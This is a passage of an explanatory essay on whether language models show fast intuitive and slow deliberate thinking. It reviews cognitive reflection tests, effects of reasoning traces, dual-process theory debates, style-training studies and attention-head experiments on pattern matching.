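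ChatGPT usually wrote out steps, which might explain its success. To test this, Hagendorff and colleagues told it to give the shortest possible answer without explaining its reasoning. ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy didn't change significantly, but ChatGPT-4's fell from 95% to 88%, and its tempting wrong answers rose from none to 10%. Writing out steps didn't guarantee that the older davinci-003 would succeed. When the researchers told it to use algebra, its accuracy rose from 5% to 28%, but wrong answers other than the tempting ones rose from 15% to 43%, because it often set up or carried out the algebra badly.

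The results were similar for 50 questions that contain a false assumption and need no arithmetic. A classic example is "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", although the ark was Noah's. davinci-003 missed the false assumption in 72% of the questions and people missed it in 64%, while ChatGPT-4 detected it in 88%.

### Intuition or hidden calculation?

Hagendorff and colleagues attribute ChatGPT's correct short answers to "well developed intuition", like that of a person who has seen many similar puzzles. They showed that davinci-003 could acquire such an intuition from solved examples in its prompt. Two examples raised its accuracy from 2% to 92% on the widget problems, and seven raised it from 12% to 92% on the doubling problems. Accuracy on the bat-and-ball problems rose more slowly, from 0% to 78% after 30 examples.

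Each type has a shortcut. The answer to a widget problem is the duration that the question mentions, and the answer to a doubling problem is the total time minus one unit. For the bat and ball, it is:

price of the ball = (total price − price difference) ÷ 2

A model that has learned these shortcuts can answer correctly without examining the problem. But a model could also work out the price of the ball within a forward pass, since that takes only a subtraction and a division. Hagendorff and colleagues assume that models lack the infrastructure for System 2 processes inside a pass, so they treat every answer without written steps as a product of System 1. That assumption is harder to defend now that researchers have found models combining facts within a single pass.

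Accuracy can't separate the two explanations, because both predict correct answers. Researchers could separate them by changing a model's internal numbers, as they did in the Dallas and Austin example, or by testing it on similar-looking problems on which the shortcut gives wrong answers. Even then, the contrast may be partly a matter of wording, since a learned habit of subtracting and halving is also a calculation.

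### Later tests with new questions

*Imperfectly Imperfect* (Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues, 2026) used four established reflection questions and four newly assembled ones. One established question asks how much dirt is in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. The correct answer is none, because a hole is empty, but the tempting answer is 27 cubic feet. On the newly assembled questions, 473 adults answered 36% correctly and gave the tempting answer to 41%.

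Familiarity seems to matter for people too. On the established questions, people gave the tempting answer 16% of the time if they had seen the question before and 34% if they hadn't. Some of this gap may come from other differences between the two groups.

The models answered while playing imaginary people, whose descriptions included a level of reflectiveness from 0 to 4. Claude Sonnet 4.6, without extended thinking, answered all eight questions correctly for every one of its characters, however unreflective. These are the percentages of tempting answers from three other models, based on about 1,200 answers at each setting:

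| Model | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 12.7% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1% | 0% |

So some current models avoid these traps on less familiar questions, even without a reasoning trace. Reasoning also made two of the models more likely to give the tempting answer, the opposite of what a simple System 1 and System 2 account predicts. They probably used the trace to work out what a careless person would say. If so, a model can do extra work to produce an answer that would suggest haste in a person.

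Models can also do well on trick questions without doing well on related tasks. In *Decoding Stumpers*, Goldstein, Havin and colleagues (2023) tested models on riddles that people find hard to solve but easy to check. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 solved about 58% of them and people 38%. But when they had to choose between a right and a wrong solution, most of the models did worse than chance, while people who had solved the riddle always chose correctly. Goldstein and colleagues regard checking as a System 2 task, so these models were better than people at the step that takes insight but worse at the deliberate one. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) reports that models failed systematically when asked to write new reflection questions, explain why the unsuitable ones failed and try again.

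### Do psychologists agree that there are two systems?

Psychologists dispute the System 1 and System 2 account of human thinking, which researchers usually take for granted when they apply the labels to models. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2022) criticizes the assumption that intuition cannot produce some answers. In experiments by Bence Bago and De Neys, people answered the bat-and-ball problem under time pressure while remembering a visual pattern, which left little room for deliberation. They could then think again and change their answer. Many of those who finally gave the correct answer, 5 cents, had already given it under pressure.

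This is close to what ChatGPT-4 did when it had to answer briefly. It means a correct answer isn't a reliable sign of deliberation, even in people. De Neys also sees a problem in the usual account of how people switch from intuition to deliberation. If only deliberation could produce the logical answer, it's unclear how people would know, before deliberating, that they needed to.

Other critics doubt that the features of each system belong together. According to Roitman's summary, Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued in 2009 that speed, consciousness and effort don't always occur together, so a process can be fast yet deliberate or slow yet automatic. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) discuss a version of the theory in which one type of process is intentional, controllable, conscious and inefficient, and the other is unintentional, uncontrollable, unconscious and efficient. These four features allow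 16 combinations, so this version is correct only if the other 14 are rare or absent.

The forum post *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* recounts one of their counterexamples, the bat-and-ball problem itself. The thought "10 cents" is uncontrollable because people can't stop it from coming to mind, but it is also intentional because it comes to mind only if they are trying to solve the problem.

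Evans and Stanovich had already replied to objections of this kind in 2013. They wrote that critics treat dual-process theories as if they were all the same, and that the objections are sound against some theories but overstated. In their own theory, a Type 1 process quickly supplies a default answer, which Type 2 thinking sometimes replaces. They define Type 2 only by working memory and hypothetical thought, so a fast deliberate process doesn't contradict the theory. A commentary, *Only One?* (2013), objects that the resulting theory looks much like the single-process theory it is supposed to oppose.

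In *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues, 2018), Evans, Stanovich, De Neys and their colleagues replied to Melnikoff and Bargh that current theorists had explicitly rejected the version of the distinction the two had attacked. Thus, although De Neys disagrees with Evans and Stanovich about how intuition and deliberation interact, he agrees with them that the distinction is worth keeping.

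The defence works, but it makes the label less useful for Kambhampati's purposes. If the features don't always occur together, nobody can infer that a model lacks the abilities of System 2 just because it is automatic or fast, and each ability needs separate evidence.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) attributes intuition and deliberation to the same process. It models intuition as an immediate response or a short chain of thought, and deliberation as a long chain. On this account, the answers "10 cents" and "5 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem come from one mechanism running for different lengths of time. This describes a language model's generation loop well, but that doesn't show it is the right theory of people.

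### Training a model in either style

Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, tried to move models toward one system or the other. They built a set of 2,000 questions, each with an intuitive answer and an analytical one. For example, when the question is whether a fasting diet works, the intuitive answer cites the celebrities who follow it, and the analytical one calls for scientific evidence. GPT-4o wrote most of the material, and an expert checked it and revised about a fifth of the answers. The researchers also adjusted the lengths so that both kinds of answer averaged 82 to 84 tokens.

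They then trained copies of two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, to prefer one kind of answer. These are Llama's scores with one of the two training methods they used:

| Test | Before training | Analytical style | Intuitive style |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddSub (arithmetic) | 82.5% | 89.9% | 80.8% |
| SingleEq (arithmetic) | 90.7% | 94.4% | 77.2% |
| GSM8K (school math) | 78.5% | 79.4% | 77.0% |
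| CSQA (common sense) | 71.4% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | 67.6% | 60.9% | 68.2% |

Analytical training helped with arithmetic, although the training questions were about everyday judgments on subjects such as diets and job interviews. Intuitive training raised common-sense scores by only about one percentage point. The large gap on StrategyQA arose because analytical training made Llama worse, and it almost disappeared with the other training method. The study is therefore decent evidence that step-by-step answers aren't best for everything, but weak evidence that an intuitive style is an advantage.

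It's also doubtful that the training created two kinds of thinking. The intuitively trained models sounded more certain and used fewer words such as "might" and "possibly", while the analytical ones tended to write longer answers. Both still produced each token with a full forward pass. When Ziabari and colleagues mixed the two kinds of answer in seven different proportions, accuracy changed gradually from one extreme to the other. This fits a spectrum of styles, though changing the mix could also change how often a model uses each of two distinct ways of answering.

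### Pattern matching in everyday reasoning

Critics often treat a model's sensitivity to irrelevant details as proof that it matches patterns instead of reasoning. Kambhampati's group made this argument using renamed planning problems. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested whether irrelevant details affect people too. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios with two possible endings.

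In one scenario, coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. Asked whether the coffee gets warmer or colder, 79% of people correctly chose "colder". When the researchers changed the coffee to stew, fewer than 1% chose "colder". People also did better when Chicago was north of Ali than when a painting was, although turning around doesn't move either one. Overall, people answered 71% of the questions correctly. A second group of 70 people tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same question again, so carelessness can't explain all the errors.

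Many of the scenarios that were hard for people were also hard for the models. The accuracy of Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, had a correlation of 0.89 with people's accuracy across types of scenario. Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the cause in Gemma's attention heads, the parallel parts of the attention step. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its output for a slightly different scenario. Some heads affected the answer mainly when the difference between the scenarios was relevant, such as "north" changed to "south", and others mainly when it was irrelevant, such as "painting" changed to "mountain".

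Switching off the heads that responded to irrelevant content made the model much less similar to people, while switching off the more abstract heads reduced the similarity less than switching off heads at random. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that everyday reasoning in both people and models relies heavily on pattern matching.

The conclusion is stronger for Gemma than for people, because the researchers didn't examine people's brains. It's also unsurprising that attention heads sensitive to content help reproduce errors that depend on content. The most accurate models, DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%), resembled people less, and the study can't show how they achieved that accuracy. But it does undermine the inference that a system doesn't reason if irrelevant content affects its answers, since the same inference would apply to the human participants.

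### Comparing models with the two systems

The System 1 and System 2 distinction fits language models least well on speed. A model uses the same kind of forward pass to produce an immediate answer and a long reasoning trace, whereas the labels suggest a fast process and a slow one.

Reasoning models tend to write more on problems that take people longer, so their effort varies with difficulty much as human effort does. But people also find effort unpleasant and often avoid it, and models have no known counterpart to that feeling.

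Rule-following used to be a standard way to tell the systems apart. In Roitman's summary of the classic theory, System 1 works by association and System 2 by rules. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer have argued that intuitive and deliberate judgments both follow rules, which would mean that rule-following can't distinguish them. The evidence from models is also mixed. Gemma's answers depended on whether an object was a painting or a mountain, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nearly as many planning problems with random names as with ordinary ones. People can follow a rule regardless of content, as in long division, but the scenarios about Ali show that they often don't.

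Hypothetical thought is half of Evans and Stanovich's definition of Type 2, and models show some signs of it. The chess network Leela represents future moves within a single pass, though the System 1 label would suggest only an immediate reaction. The role-playing experiment may be another example. To answer as an unreflective person, a model has to keep that person's mistaken belief apart from the correct answer, which resembles cognitive decoupling. Claude Sonnet 5 did this much more often with reasoning on.

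But it may have been applying a crude rule, such as "unreflective people get these wrong". People's scores on the two sets of reflection questions correlated at only 0.36. In Weatherhead and colleagues' full simulations, the correlation was 0.88 to 0.97 for the three models whose scores varied, as if each character was fooled by either all the questions or none of them.

Reasoning models come closest to System 2 in working memory, the other half of the definition, because a trace holds intermediate results. One proposal, from the forum post on working memory, is that human System 2 consists of System 1 operations that pass their results through working memory. A model does nearly the same thing when it reads its own text.

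Human working memory and a model's context have different limits, however. People can keep only a few things in mind, so a second task, such as remembering a list of digits, interferes with Type 2 thinking much more than with Type 1. Psychologists use this interference to distinguish the two types. A model's context holds far more, and the model uses it in every forward pass, even when it answers in one word. Extra material can also disrupt these immediate answers. For example, unrelated text made the largest models much worse at combining two facts. By the psychologists' test, that would be a sign of Type 2 thinking in a single forward pass.
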